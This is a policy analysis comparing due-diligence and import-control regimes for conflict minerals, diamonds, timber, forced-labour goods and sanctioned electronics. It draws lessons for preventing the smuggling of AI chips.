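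Nobody can make an H100 in a secret laboratory, so smugglers who lose access to legal chips can't easily replace them. Each shipment of chips that a certificate stops therefore matters more than a stopped shipment of morphine. But smugglers would also have a stronger reason to forge certificates or bribe officials, so certificates would probably work less well for chips than they have for medical narcotics, where diversion has been low.

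The estimates of need would be much harder to copy for AI chips. A health ministry can work out roughly how much morphine its hospitals will use, but no ministry knows how much computing power a country needs. A cloud company might triple its order because it found a new customer, and that would not be suspicious. A national limit would also restrict the growth of the country's AI industry, so governments would argue about it, as they rarely do about morphine.

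Officials could use electricity as a rough substitute. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a data centre with 50 megawatts for its servers could run at most 5,000 of them, or 40,000 chips. If its owner asked for a certificate for 60,000 chips, the ministry could refuse until the owner explained where the other 20,000 would go. Officials would catch a company with no data centre this way, but they would miss one that filled half its building and smuggled the chips meant for the other half.

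Importing governments differ most in their willingness to cooperate. China has no reason to certify that its companies obey American rules, though it has shown it can approve purchases individually when it wants to. Malaysia's request for a list of buyers suggests it would use better information if it had it. Singapore has the procedure and is already prosecuting suspected diverters. A smaller country that hopes to attract data centres might sign whatever its investors ask it to sign.

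The supplying state can threaten a government that won't cooperate, but it may not want to carry out the threat. Under a Cold War law, the United States could cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. By July 1955 the president had considered such cases eight times, involving $17.6 million of goods, and had continued the aid each time. Governments that tolerate chip smuggling may likewise doubt that BIS would carry out its threats against an important ally over a few hundred servers.

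Records could be better for chips than for drugs, though at present they are worse. The Board can only compare total quantities of morphine, because one kilogram is like another, but two governments could match chips one by one using their serial numbers. The exporting state would put the numbers on its licence, and the importing state would confirm them on arrival. Customs officers would need to know which servers contain AI chips, and a general tariff code for computers doesn't identify them. They would also have to record the chips' final destination. Even honest governments have confused transit countries with trading partners in their narcotics reports, and AI servers often pass through several places.

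Large Chinese orders for weaker graphics cards suggest that substitution would be a problem for chips, as it is for drug precursors. Governments would do better to define the controlled goods by performance than by name, and to include large orders of weaker chips. Even then, developers could rent chips instead of buying them.

Finally, chips last for years, whereas patients use up morphine, so a certificate for chips would have to start a record that the owner keeps up to date. Durability also makes checking easier, because an official can ask a data centre to show the chips it is already using, which is impossible with morphine that a hospital has given to patients.

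## Did due diligence on conflict minerals and diamonds change the trade?

Due diligence on conflict minerals changed who bought from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, but there is little evidence that it made the region safer. In 2010 the United States told manufacturers to find out whether their minerals were financing armed groups there, and many buyers stopped buying from the region. For rough diamonds, governments instead require certificates and ban trade with countries outside the certification scheme. These controls have closed legal markets to some offenders, but smugglers and governments have found ways around them.

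### A duty to ask, but no ban on buying

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of July 2010, covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. The first three, known in the trade as the 3Ts, go into products such as solder, capacitors and cutting tools. Congress believed that armed groups in eastern Congo were getting part of their money from the mines, for example by taxing the miners. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make publicly traded companies report on their use of the minerals. The SEC adopted its rule in 2012, and the first reports came in 2014.

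A company takes up to three steps:

1. It works out whether any product that it makes, or pays others to make, needs one of the four minerals.
2. It makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by asking its suppliers, to see whether the minerals may have come from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries.
3. If they may have, and they may not be scrap, it traces their source and chain of custody by a recognised method and tries to find out whether they benefited armed groups.

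A company that discovers its tin paid for a militia can lawfully keep buying it. Kavanagh explains in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that the company must report the purchase but faces no sanction for making it. Congress was relying on embarrassment to discourage such purchases, whereas the rules on illegal timber and forced-labour goods ban the goods themselves.

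Companies had less reason to fear embarrassment after an appeals court ruled in 2014, on free-speech grounds, that they need not declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". SEC staff then said that only companies that call their products conflict-free need an independent audit. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counts only seven audits among the 1,017 filings of 2023.

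The European Union put the duty on a different buyer, the company that imports the ores and metals themselves. Since January 2021, its regulation has bound importers above annual thresholds meant to cover at least 95% of import volumes. They must check supplies from conflict areas anywhere in the world, and national authorities inspect their records afterwards. An importer deals directly with the trader or smelter and can refuse to pay until it sees the papers, which an American carmaker six suppliers away can't do. But a company that imports finished phones has no duty under the regulation, whatever metal is in them. The studies discussed below all concern the American law.

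### Why the checks concentrate on smelters

A manufacturer can rarely trace its tin back to a mine by itself. It may have about 1,000 suppliers over many tiers, and some electronic components go back and forth between the same factories several times. But ore from thousands of mines passes through a limited number of smelters and refiners before the metal goes out to many buyers, so GAO calls these smelters and refiners a "choke point". They are also the last good place to check where tin, tantalum and tungsten came from, because smelting removes the other rock in the ore that can help identify its origin.

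Most companies therefore start by asking their suppliers which smelters the metal came from, then check those smelters against a list of plants that have passed an industry audit. The smelters rely on schemes at the mines, where workers bag ore from approved sites and attach a numbered tag. In 2023 an estimated 95% of filing companies surveyed their suppliers, and 79% used data from a smelter audit programme. Private auditors do some of the work of a central inspectorate, and one audit can serve hundreds of manufacturers.

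This has made companies better informed, though many still can't answer the main question. According to figures that GAO published in 2023, only 30% of companies could reach even a preliminary finding about origin in 2014, and 49% could in 2015. By 2023 the estimate was 63%. Yet of the companies that went on to trace their minerals in 2023, 62% still could not determine where they came from. The later step is harder because a company needs only a reason for suspicion at the first stage, but must then identify the actual source. (The 2023 estimates come from a random sample of 100 filings, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.)

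Only 15% of the companies that traced their minerals could say whether the minerals had financed armed groups, and all of these companies said they had not. Conditions at the mines suggest that these companies are not typical. The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups, soldiers or armed criminal networks interfering at 35% of small-scale 3T sites and 55% of small-scale gold sites. Companies probably find it easiest to give an answer when their supply chains are least exposed to such interference.

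The smelters regard their sources as commercially sensitive, so some audit programmes publish only one combined list of source countries for all the plants they cover. Some smelters have left the programmes because many of their customers don't have to report to the SEC. The tags can also be false. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used tagging scheme had let ore from unapproved mines, some of them controlled by armed groups, go out with tags from approved ones.

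A single check at a stage with few companies could help with AI chips too, but the chip trade has the fewest companies at the start, where TSMC makes the chips and Nvidia sells them. A smelter's audit can establish where minerals came from for everyone further down the chain, whereas a chip regulator mainly wants to know where a chip will go next, which may change with every resale. The closest equivalents to smelters on the buyers' side are the few major distributors and the large data centres, though a smuggler can avoid both.

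### The buyers who left

Many companies decided that it was easier to stop buying from eastern Congo than to prove that their minerals weren't funding the conflict. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes how this happened before the SEC had written its rule. In 2011 two coalitions of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, HP, Dell and Nokia, announced that they would stop buying from smelters that couldn't show their minerals were conflict-free. As a result, the Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying from the country.

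The choke point made the withdrawal worse, because one smelter's decision closed most of the market to honest and dishonest miners alike. Manufacturers lost little by buying elsewhere, because Congo supplied only a tiny fraction of the world's tin, tungsten and gold and about 15% of its tantalum ore.

Official exports of the 3Ts fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could explain some of the fall, but *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) also found evidence of reduced mining in satellite images, which showed deforestation slowing around 3T mines but not around gold mines. Some trade continued because Chinese buyers outside the law's reach, who cared least about armed groups, kept buying at a large discount.

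The loss of income may have increased infant deaths. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016), a study of deaths among infants born before 2013, estimates that the policy raised the probability of infant death in villages near the targeted mines by at least 143%. The researchers also find suggestive evidence that mothers used fewer health-care goods and services for their babies. The study period includes a six-month mining ban by Congo's government, so the estimate probably reflects that ban as well as the boycott.

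In the chip trade, sellers are more likely to withdraw than buyers are. When chips are scarce, a seller that can sell its whole supply in Europe or the United States loses little by refusing a Malaysian cloud company whose paperwork would take a month to check. Nvidia's cuts to its list of approved customers in Asia may be an early example. They could leave honest companies with the least careful sellers, much as Congolese miners were left with the least careful buyers.

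### Did the violence fall?

Most studies find that violence rose after the law, particularly around gold mines. They compare territories where the law should have mattered most with others in the same region where it should have mattered less, before and after July 2010. This controls for permanent differences between territories, such as geography, and for anything that affected the whole region in the same month, such as an election.

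*Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem, 2023) objects that violence can spill over from one group of territories into the other, so such comparisons may understate the effect. It instead treats Congo and all its neighbours as affected and compares them with places further away. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026), which covers the longest period, returns to the comparison within eastern Congo and extends it to 2022.

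| Study | Period | Mines in the data | Main finding on violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | 659 | More looting, and battles moved towards gold areas |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | 2,282 | Battles up 44%, looting up 51% and violence against civilians up 28% in territories with an average number of gold mines |
| Bloem | Until 2016 | Not the basis of the comparison | The probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled |
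| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | About 2,800 | Violent events 69% more likely in affected territories with an average number of gold mines |

Parker and Vadheim explain the looting with the theory of the "stationary bandit". An armed group that lives by taxing a mine has a reason to leave the miners enough to keep working. When nobody buys the ore, the group loses that reason and may instead rob people or fight for a gold mine. Gold was the obvious alternative because it is easy to hide and melt, and because most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC's rule doesn't reach. Bloem adds that the number of workers at the 3T mines in his data fell by 42 to 51%, which may have left more men willing to join armed groups.

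In Rockmore and colleagues' main model, each gold mine in an affected territory adds about 0.1 percentage points to the monthly chance of a violent event there after the law. The risk would therefore have risen by roughly 10 points more in a territory with 100 gold mines than in one with none. (The average risk across all territories and months was 18%.) Rockmore and colleagues find no such effect for 3T mines. GAO's 2024 report gives a range of 43 to 95% for the average affected territory with gold mines. It uses the same data and method and appears to be the same work, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

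The law's effect is hard to separate from that of the Congolese mining ban. President Joseph Kabila banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, starting less than two months after Congress passed the law. The studies within Congo count those provinces as affected by the law, and Rockmore and colleagues treat the ban as part of the reaction to the law. Bloem's wider comparison doesn't isolate the law's effect either, because the ban happened in one of the countries he counts as affected.

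A longer data series helps with this problem. The six-month ban took up about a fifth of the post-law period in Parker and Vadheim's data, but only 4% in the data to 2022. The ban alone is unlikely to explain a difference that lasts 12 years.

Researchers have also tried to rule out other explanations. Rising gold prices could have attracted armed groups even without the law, so Rockmore and colleagues account for world prices and the number of mines in each territory. Their results for gold are similar when they end the analysis in 2016, before a rise in violence that experts link to particular armed groups. The effects of a local rebellion are harder to separate from those of the law. In 2012 the M23 movement captured the capital of North Kivu, one of the provinces under the ban, and some of that violence could appear in a statistical model as an effect of the law.

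### What the law's defenders reply

The SEC told GAO that its analysis was flawed, inferred causes improperly and left out studies with different results. It also objected that GAO blamed the SEC's disclosure rule for the effects of the Act. The distinction between the rule and the Act is fair for anyone designing a new duty, because the withdrawal began before companies had to file anything. GAO replied that companies and governments were already acting in anticipation of the rule, and that its results held after it changed the model in response to the SEC's comments.

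The SEC also complained about the data on violence. From 2017 a new local monitoring project, the Kivu Security Tracker, supplied many more reports, and the share of events that it alone recorded rose from 6% in 2017 to 38% in 2018. An apparent rise in violence could therefore reflect better reporting. When Rockmore and colleagues left out the events that only the Tracker had recorded, the effect around gold mines barely changed.

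Defenders have better evidence on the 3Ts. Baik and colleagues (2024) start their comparison in 2014, when companies first filed reports. They find that conflict then became less likely in territories with 3T mines, though more likely in those with gold. Rockmore and colleagues object that all the study's data, from 2010 to 2019, come from after the law. This is a serious problem for estimating the law's total effect, but the comparison may still help show whether matters improved once buyers had a working system of checks. In one version of its model, even GAO found less violence in the territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines.

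The US State Department reported in 2017 that tracing had led to reforms that reduced armed groups' presence around tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T) mines. A 2020 study found that households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more visits from state mining officials, but didn't feel safer. These gains depend on who controls the mining areas. In December 2023, UN experts reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups were interfering widely in 3T mining.

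Some defenders of the law accept the early harm because they expect armed groups with less money to weaken eventually. Stoop and colleagues think this unlikely, because the groups have other income, such as charcoal and cannabis, and the conflict has other causes, including disputes over land. This is also a partial defense of the law, because if minerals are only one cause of the fighting, nobody should have expected a disclosure rule to bring peace.

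### Certificates for rough diamonds

The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, is stricter than Section 1502 because it blocks shipments that lack the right papers. Participants may ship rough diamonds to each other only in sealed containers, with a certificate from the exporting government that the diamonds are conflict-free. Officials in the importing country check the certificate and confirm to the exporting government that the parcel arrived, so each export should have a matching import record. Participants, which represent more than 80 countries, may not trade rough diamonds with anyone outside the scheme.

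Participants put these rules into their own laws, and no central inspectorate enforces them. Participants also publish statistics on production and trade, and accept visits from review teams of officials, industry representatives and campaigners. These checks led to the removal in 2004 of the Republic of the Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic. The Republic of the Congo was exporting large quantities of diamonds and couldn't explain where they came from. It rejoined in 2007.

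Exclusion hurts because nearly all the main trading centres take part, so an outsider has few lawful customers. China would be unlikely to join a similar scheme for chips, so that scheme would have to rely on pressure from the supplying countries.

Suspending a country doesn't stop smuggling, though. The Kimberley Process suspended the Central African Republic in 2013 after rebels seized power, and UN investigators later reported that traders were still smuggling its diamonds out through neighbouring countries. A smuggled stone is hard to pick out once it is in a parcel with legal ones. Dealers sort and mix stones from several countries, and a certificate for re-export may then give the origin as "mixed". The scheme also covers only rough stones, so cut and polished diamonds need no certificate.

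Supporters credit the Kimberley Process with cutting conflict diamonds from as much as 15% of the trade in the 1990s to less than 1%. But the wars in Sierra Leone and Angola, which had supplied many of those diamonds, both ended in 2002, before the certificates existed. The low figure also depends on defining conflict diamonds narrowly, as only those that finance rebels against a legitimate government.

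That definition excludes abuses by governments. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army killed many miners when it took over the Marange diamond fields. The Kimberley Process restricted exports from Marange but allowed them again in 2011, and Global Witness, which had helped create the scheme, left in protest. Participants decide by consensus, so a government can block changes that would affect it. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they couldn't even agree to put Russian diamonds on the agenda. The EU and the G7 countries later banned those diamonds under their own laws.

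## Did import bans on illegal timber and forced-labour goods work?

Import bans changed what entered the countries that imposed them, but there is much less evidence that they reduced illegal logging or forced labour. Some suppliers sent goods that met the rules to those countries and the rest elsewhere. The United States and the European Union banned illegally harvested timber and required importers to take care to avoid it. For goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, the United States went further and made importers prove that the goods were made without forced labour. These bans are stricter than the American conflict-minerals law, which requires only disclosure.

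### Timber: a ban and a duty of care

In 2008 Congress extended the Lacey Act, a US law of 1900 against trade in poached wildlife, to timber and other plants. The Act now makes it an offence to import, sell or buy wood cut or exported in breach of another country's laws. Importers must also declare the species, quantity, value and country of harvest of many wood products.

The government can confiscate illegal wood even if the importer had no idea where it came from. To punish the importer, prosecutors generally have to show that it knew the wood was illegal or would have known if it had taken "due care". The act doesn't list the checks that due care requires, so each company has to judge how much to investigate.

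The guitar maker Gibson settled the first well-known case in 2012. It had bought ebony from Madagascar for fingerboards after an employee visited the island and reported that exporting such wood was illegal. Gibson paid a $300,000 penalty and gave $50,000 to a conservation foundation, and the government agreed not to prosecute.

The flooring retailer Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty in 2015 and paid about $13 million. It had imported flooring made in China from oak that was illegally logged in the Russian Far East, and had declared false species and countries of harvest for some of it. The company's suppliers had used one Russian logging permit so often that Lumber Liquidators' imports alone exceeded the permitted harvest by more than 800%. Anyone who added up the shipments under that permit could have found the excess without inspecting the forest. Officials could make a similar check on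 AI chips if each import licence had a number and a quantity.

In both cases prosecutors could use warnings from inside the company. An importer that never investigates leaves less evidence of what it knew, although failing to investigate may itself be a lack of due care.

Jeffrey Prestemon, an economist at the US Forest Service, estimated in 2015 that the amendment reduced American imports of tropical hardwood lumber and hardwood plywood from countries suspected of illegal logging, and raised their prices. The American housing market collapsed at about the same time, which makes the effect hard to estimate. But a fall in demand would normally have lowered prices, so the rise suggests that the law cut off some of the supply. The estimate doesn't show whether loggers cut fewer trees or found other customers.

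The EU Timber Regulation, in force since March 2013, spells out what care means. A company that first places timber on the EU market must take three steps:

1. It collects information on the species, the quantity, the supplier, the country of harvest and compliance with that country's laws.
2. It assesses the risk that the timber is illegal, considering for example how common illegal logging is in that country and how complicated the supply chain is.
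3. If the risk is more than negligible, it reduces it by getting more documents or an independent check, or doesn't buy the timber.

A company that skips these steps commits an offence even if nobody can prove that its timber was illegal. This helps the authorities a great deal, because it is hard to prove to a European court that someone broke forestry law in Cameroon or Myanmar.

Each member state enforces the regulation itself and sets its own penalties. Britain, then a member, allowed unlimited fines and up to two years in prison, but its first prosecution, in 2017, ended with a £5,000 fine for a furniture company that had imported a sideboard from India without proper checks. When the European Commission evaluated the regulation in 2021, it found some benefits but uneven enforcement, and proposed to replace it.

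Importers could exploit differences in enforcement between member states because timber moves freely within the EU once it has arrived. Several national authorities decided that no importer could show that teak from Myanmar was legal. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2020 that traders were bringing the teak in through a Croatian company for buyers in other member states. An EU rule on AI chips would have the same weakness if each member state judged importers' papers for itself.

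### Forced labour: the importer must prove its case

US law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but the government hardly enforced the ban until Congress removed legal obstacles in 2015, according to *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Under the 1930 law, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US customs agency, still needs evidence that gives it reasonable suspicion about a particular producer before it can detain that producer's goods. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that in 2020 CBP blamed staff shortages for some dropped investigations.

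In Xinjiang, officials have little chance of getting such evidence. The region is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and Congress found credible evidence that the Chinese government was running a systematic programme of forced labour there. Researchers can't interview the workers freely, and a factory inspector couldn't either.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act relies on a rebuttable presumption, which BIS later used for chip foundries and data centre suppliers. Since June 2022, CBP has had to treat goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang as products of forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The same applies to goods from companies on the act's own Entity List, which is separate from the BIS list of the same name. The government added 43 companies in August 2026, the largest expansion so far, according to Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying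 Enforcement Landscape* (2026). That brought the list to 187, and three Chinese genomics companies joined it in October, as Newsroom America reported.

If US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) detains shirts that an American company is importing from Vietnam because it suspects that the cotton came from Xinjiang, the company has 30 days to respond to the detention notice, according to *New Compliance Tools*, a law firm's summary of CBP's guidance (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026). The company can argue that the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act doesn't apply, using purchase orders, production records and transport papers that trace the cotton from the field to the shirt. Or it can concede that the act applies and try to prove that there was no forced labour, which requires "clear and convincing evidence". A gap in the records of even one supplier can undermine the whole case, and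 signed statements are unlikely to be enough on their own.

If CBP has already determined that the cotton came from Xinjiang, it refuses the shirts entry straight away. The company can then export them, destroy them or protest within 180 days.

The presumption moves most of the cost of investigation from the government to the importer, who knows the suppliers and can refuse to pay them. Congress still gave CBP about $99 million for the law in the 2022 fiscal year. CBP has opened three laboratories that test where materials come from by measuring isotopes, variants of chemical elements whose proportions differ between places.

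The government's mistakes also hurt importers. Harris Sliwoski's *The UFLPA and Small American Importers* describes a company that lost access to the American market under an order based on the older law. CBP eventually revoked the order, but the company and its customers got no compensation for their losses. The law firm thinks the newer act exposes importers to the same risk and also makes them overcome a presumption that is exceptionally hard to rebut. A small business that buys a few pallets of clothes may have no way to make a Chinese spinning mill hand over its records.

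### What US customs has stopped

By early 2026 CBP had stopped more than 18,000 shipments under the act, with a total value of $3.81 billion, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm. The older figures show how the total grew:

| Data up to | Shipments stopped since June 2022 | Value | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 3,237 | Not given | A third of the electronics shipments released |
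| December 2023 | Over 6,000 | Over $2 billion | About 2,700 released, 2,500 denied entry and 1,000 pending |
| August 2025 | 16,755 | Nearly $3.7 billion | Not given |
| Early 2026 | Over 18,000 | $3.81 billion | About 6.5% released of those stopped in fiscal 2025 |

By December 2023, CBP had released slightly more shipments than it had denied, according to Kharon's *CBP Releases Latest Figures on Forced Labor Enforcement*. The release rate in fiscal 2025 was much lower. CBP may have become better at choosing which shipments to detain, or importers may have stopped defending low-value ones, since the average value of a shipment also fell.

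In the March 2023 figures, electronics made up half of the stopped shipments and nearly 90% of their value, mostly because of solar panels, according to International Trade Today's *Solar Dominates Shipments Stopped Under UFLPA, Though Excluded at Much Lower Rate* (2023). CBP had released 552 of the 1,627 electronics shipments by then. Solar companies had known since 2020 that they were heavily exposed to Xinjiang, so some had started collecting the paperwork early.

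McAllister and colleagues count 17,651 shipments detained in the 19 months to April 2026, of which 10,959 (62%) were denied entry. Electronics made up about 60% of the value of the detained shipments. These counts are hard to reconcile with Troutman Pepper Locke's, which show only about 7,325 shipments in fiscal 2025 and just over 18,000 since 2022. The values differ too. McAllister and colleagues give a total of only $295 million, or about $17,000 per shipment, while Troutman Pepper Locke's figures since 2022 average about $210,000. CBP updated its online statistics in 2026, so the two firms may have used different versions. The share of electronics is probably safer to use than the number of shipments, because it is large in both sets of figures.

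The law firms also disagree about the trend. McAllister and colleagues think enforcement in fiscal 2026 is generally in line with the year before, while Covington sees a marked fall in detentions since January 2025. CSIS found that CBP stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, so its total could be high even if detentions fell during the year. The sudden drop to 14 looks much more like a lapse in enforcement than better compliance, because importers can't all have changed suppliers in one month.

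### Did importers change their suppliers?

Direct imports from Xinjiang did not fall at once. Xinjiang's exports to the United States more than doubled from July to August 2022, reaching $56.8 million, according to Chinese customs data reported by the South China Morning Post. But RAND, a research institute, later found that direct imports fell steeply between December 2021, when the act became law, and early 2023. Imports of other Chinese goods at risk of forced labour fell only slightly.

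CSIS gives more detailed evidence from individual industries. American vinyl flooring depended heavily on PVC plastic from Xinjiang. When CBP began detaining flooring in March 2023, imports fell 48% from a year earlier, and executives said they had moved their purchases elsewhere. The main PVC producers were not yet on the Entity List, so the detentions seem to have caused the change.

A German carmaker found parts from a newly listed Chinese supplier in cars on their way to American ports. It told CBP, which let it hold the cars in port while it replaced the part. Researchers had publicly linked the supplier to the carmaker in 2022, but the carmaker acted only after the listing exposed it to losses. According to Congress, other carmakers that used the same supplier were less open about it.

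The BBC tested tomato paste labelled as Italian. Some packages in the United Kingdom and the EU contained tomatoes from China, which the BBC traced to Xinjiang, but none of those it tested in the United States did. The comparison is useful because it covers similar products under different laws. The BBC tested only a sample from shops, and American retailers may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with CBP's detentions keeping Xinjiang tomatoes out of the United States.

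In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of companies compared their suppliers with the Entity List, but 68% looked no further than their direct suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers. RAND found that American companies remained considerably exposed to firms with ties to Xinjiang in the second, third and fourth tiers of their supply chains. The requirement to trace cotton back to the field therefore demands much more than most importers do before CBP detains their goods.

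### Where the goods went instead

An import ban can keep harmfully produced goods out of one country without reducing their production. Suppose the world buys 100 tonnes of polysilicon, the material for solar panels, including 41 tonnes from Xinjiang. The United States buys 10 tonnes, about four of them from Xinjiang. If it bans Xinjiang polysilicon, its suppliers can take all 10 tonnes from the 59 produced elsewhere. Other countries then buy the remaining 49 tonnes and all 41 from Xinjiang, which sells as much as before.

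The result changes if enough countries join the ban. If countries with a ban bought 70 of the 100 tonnes, the others would want only 30, leaving 11 tonnes from Xinjiang without a buyer at the old price. The countries with the ban would be 11 tonnes short, which would encourage someone to build a plant outside Xinjiang. How far a ban reduces production therefore depends on how much of the market it closes and how easily the remaining buyers can absorb the goods.

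The solar industry has done much of this sorting. The largest Chinese panel makers set up separate production lines for the United States using polysilicon from outside China, according to Bernreuter Research, a consultancy cited by CSIS. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make polysilicon for solar panels fell from about 41% in 2021 to 24.8%. This does not by itself show that forced labour declined, because the industry was growing. If world capacity grew by more than about 65% over the period, Xinjiang's own capacity increased. Xinjiang's share of China's production of the cruder silicon used to make polysilicon has risen to 53%.

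Importers can also send detained goods to another country. In KPMG's survey, 45% of the companies that had a shipment stopped re-exported it. This is legal, but Anti-Slavery International's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act one year on* warns that markets without similar laws could become dumping grounds for these goods. CSIS suggests that when CBP knows where a rejected shipment is going, it should at least tell that country's customs service.

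Other goods reach the United States through factories in third countries. By December 2023, 34% of the shipments CBP had inspected came from Vietnam, the same share as from China. An inspected shipment may turn out to be free of forced labour, so these shares show where CBP was looking. ChinaFile's *Can a New U.S. Law Prevent Uyghur Forced Labor?* describes how the Chinese group Hongdou kept producing for international markets in places such as Cambodia while US law barred goods from its Chinese plants. In October 2026, American lawmakers were still asking the Department of Homeland Security about goods processed in third countries, according to IANS's *US lawmakers escalate pressure on DHS over Xinjiang-linked forced‑labour imports* (2026).

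Documents from these countries have also become less reliable. Jamestown Foundation's *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* cites Oritain, a company that tests where materials come from, which found discrepancies between the claimed origin of cotton and its test results. Strict document requirements give suppliers a reason to forge paperwork, so CBP needs its laboratories to check it.

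The effect on Uyghur workers is uncertain. Listed companies lost customers, and in March 2025 the Communist Party's secretary in Xinjiang called the sanctions "one of the biggest challenges in the region's development". But the Chinese government has protected some of the targeted companies with subsidies and cheap loans. It also reported more than three million labour transfers in 2023, a significant increase on the year before. CSIS thinks American pressure has contributed to some improvements, such as fewer people in detention, but admits the law may also have encouraged the government to expand the transfers.

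CSIS still calls the law's impact "enormous" and argues that nobody considers the law against murder a failure because some murderers go free. That is a fair reply to people who expect CBP to catch every shipment, but it doesn't address displacement, since a law that only moved murders to the next town would not reduce the number of murders. The law's best-supported achievement is that fewer forced-labour goods reach American shops. This matters even if production continues, because Americans then fund less of it.

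The US government is now trying to get other countries to block forced-labour goods. The US Trade Representative investigated 60 economies and concluded that 54 had no effective ban on forced-labour imports and that the other six failed to enforce theirs, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026). It judged that these gaps helped companies get around American restrictions. New tariffs on all 60 took effect on 24 July 2026. The EU's ban will apply from December 2027. It is too early to tell whether the tariffs will lead to bans that governments enforce or bans that exist mainly to satisfy Washington.

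Displacement would work differently for AI chips, because the danger depends on where the chips end up and the transit countries are easy to replace. A cotton producer that is shut out of the American market loses a very large customer. If Malaysia blocks smuggled chips, smugglers can send them through Indonesia instead, and the buyer in China may notice only a higher price. Malaysia could eliminate its illicit chip imports without reducing the number of chips that reach China. But very few companies supply the chips, so the states where those companies are based could require the same documents from buyers in every country at once, which nobody can do for cotton.

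### Tracing goods to a plot of land

The EU Deforestation Regulation, which replaces the Timber Regulation, requires importers to identify the land where their goods were produced. It covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya, along with many products made from them. After two postponements, it is due to apply to large and medium companies from 30 December 2026 and to micro and small ones from 30 June 2027, as Mondaq's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) confirms. The later date doesn't cover products already subject to the Timber Regulation, according to Rzeczpospolita's *EUDR. Coraz mniej czasu na uporządkowanie łańcucha dostaw*, so small timber importers get less extra time.

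The goods must have been produced legally in their country of origin, on land where nobody has cleared forest since 31 December 2020. The fixed date is a major change from the Timber Regulation, which let a government make logging acceptable to European buyers by legalising it. Before placing the goods on the EU market, the first company to do so must file a due diligence statement in the Commission's information system, confirming that the risk of a breach is negligible or nil. According to HotNews.ro's *30 decembrie 2026*, the company must also collect the geographical coordinates of the plots where the goods were produced.

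An official in Hamburg can use the coordinates to compare satellite images of a Brazilian soya field from 2020 and today, without travelling or asking the farmer. That makes the importer's statement much easier to check than a certificate from a forestry ministry. But the images don't prove that the soya grew in that field. A trader could give the coordinates of a farm with no recent deforestation for beans grown on newly cleared land. Officials can catch the most obvious cases by comparing the declared quantity with what the field could yield, much as they could have compared Lumber Liquidators' imports with the logging permit.

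The Commission also sorts countries by risk. Belarus, Russia, Myanmar and North Korea are high-risk, countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are standard-risk, and about 140 others, including China and the United States, are low-risk. Each year national authorities must check at least 9% of the companies dealing in goods from high-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 1% for low-risk ones. The category depends on where the raw material was produced, so an importer of furniture from China still has to find out where the trees grew. Otherwise a trader could get lighter checks by sending Brazilian wood through a Chinese factory.

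Coordinates would be less useful for AI chips, because owners can move servers. A satellite image could reveal that a buyer has no data centre, but it can't show how many chips a data centre contains.

In September 2026 the EU changed the list of products covered. It removed leather, for example, and will add instant coffee and some palm-oil derivatives from 30 December 2027. It also exempted second-hand goods, which is sensible for products like furniture because buying them used hardly encourages deforestation. The same exemption for chips would be a serious mistake, because smugglers could sell new chips as used.

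With months to go before the regulation applies, some governments are not ready to enforce it. The Commission has begun legal proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland because they had not appointed the responsible authorities or had not told the Commission which ones they were, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda*. The four countries have two months to reply. If any of them still has no working authority when the rules take effect, importers with weak documentation could bring goods in there and sell them across the EU, as the teak traders did through Croatia.

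## What do the sanctions on Russia show about buyers' promises?

The sanctions on Russia suggest that a buyer's promise restrains trade mainly when a bank or insurer has something to lose if the promise is false. A promise that only the exporter can enforce is much weaker. Among sanctioned trades, Russia's purchases of Western electronics most resemble the trade in AI chips. In both, distributors sell the goods worldwide, the buyer is determined, and the goods can pass through many countries that have not joined the ban.

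### The shared list and the promise not to resell

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their partners restricted exports of many electronic goods to Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security worked with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom on the Common High Priority List, which identifies the goods that matter most for Russian weapons. The list has 50 customs codes in four tiers, from integrated circuits to the machines that make and test components.

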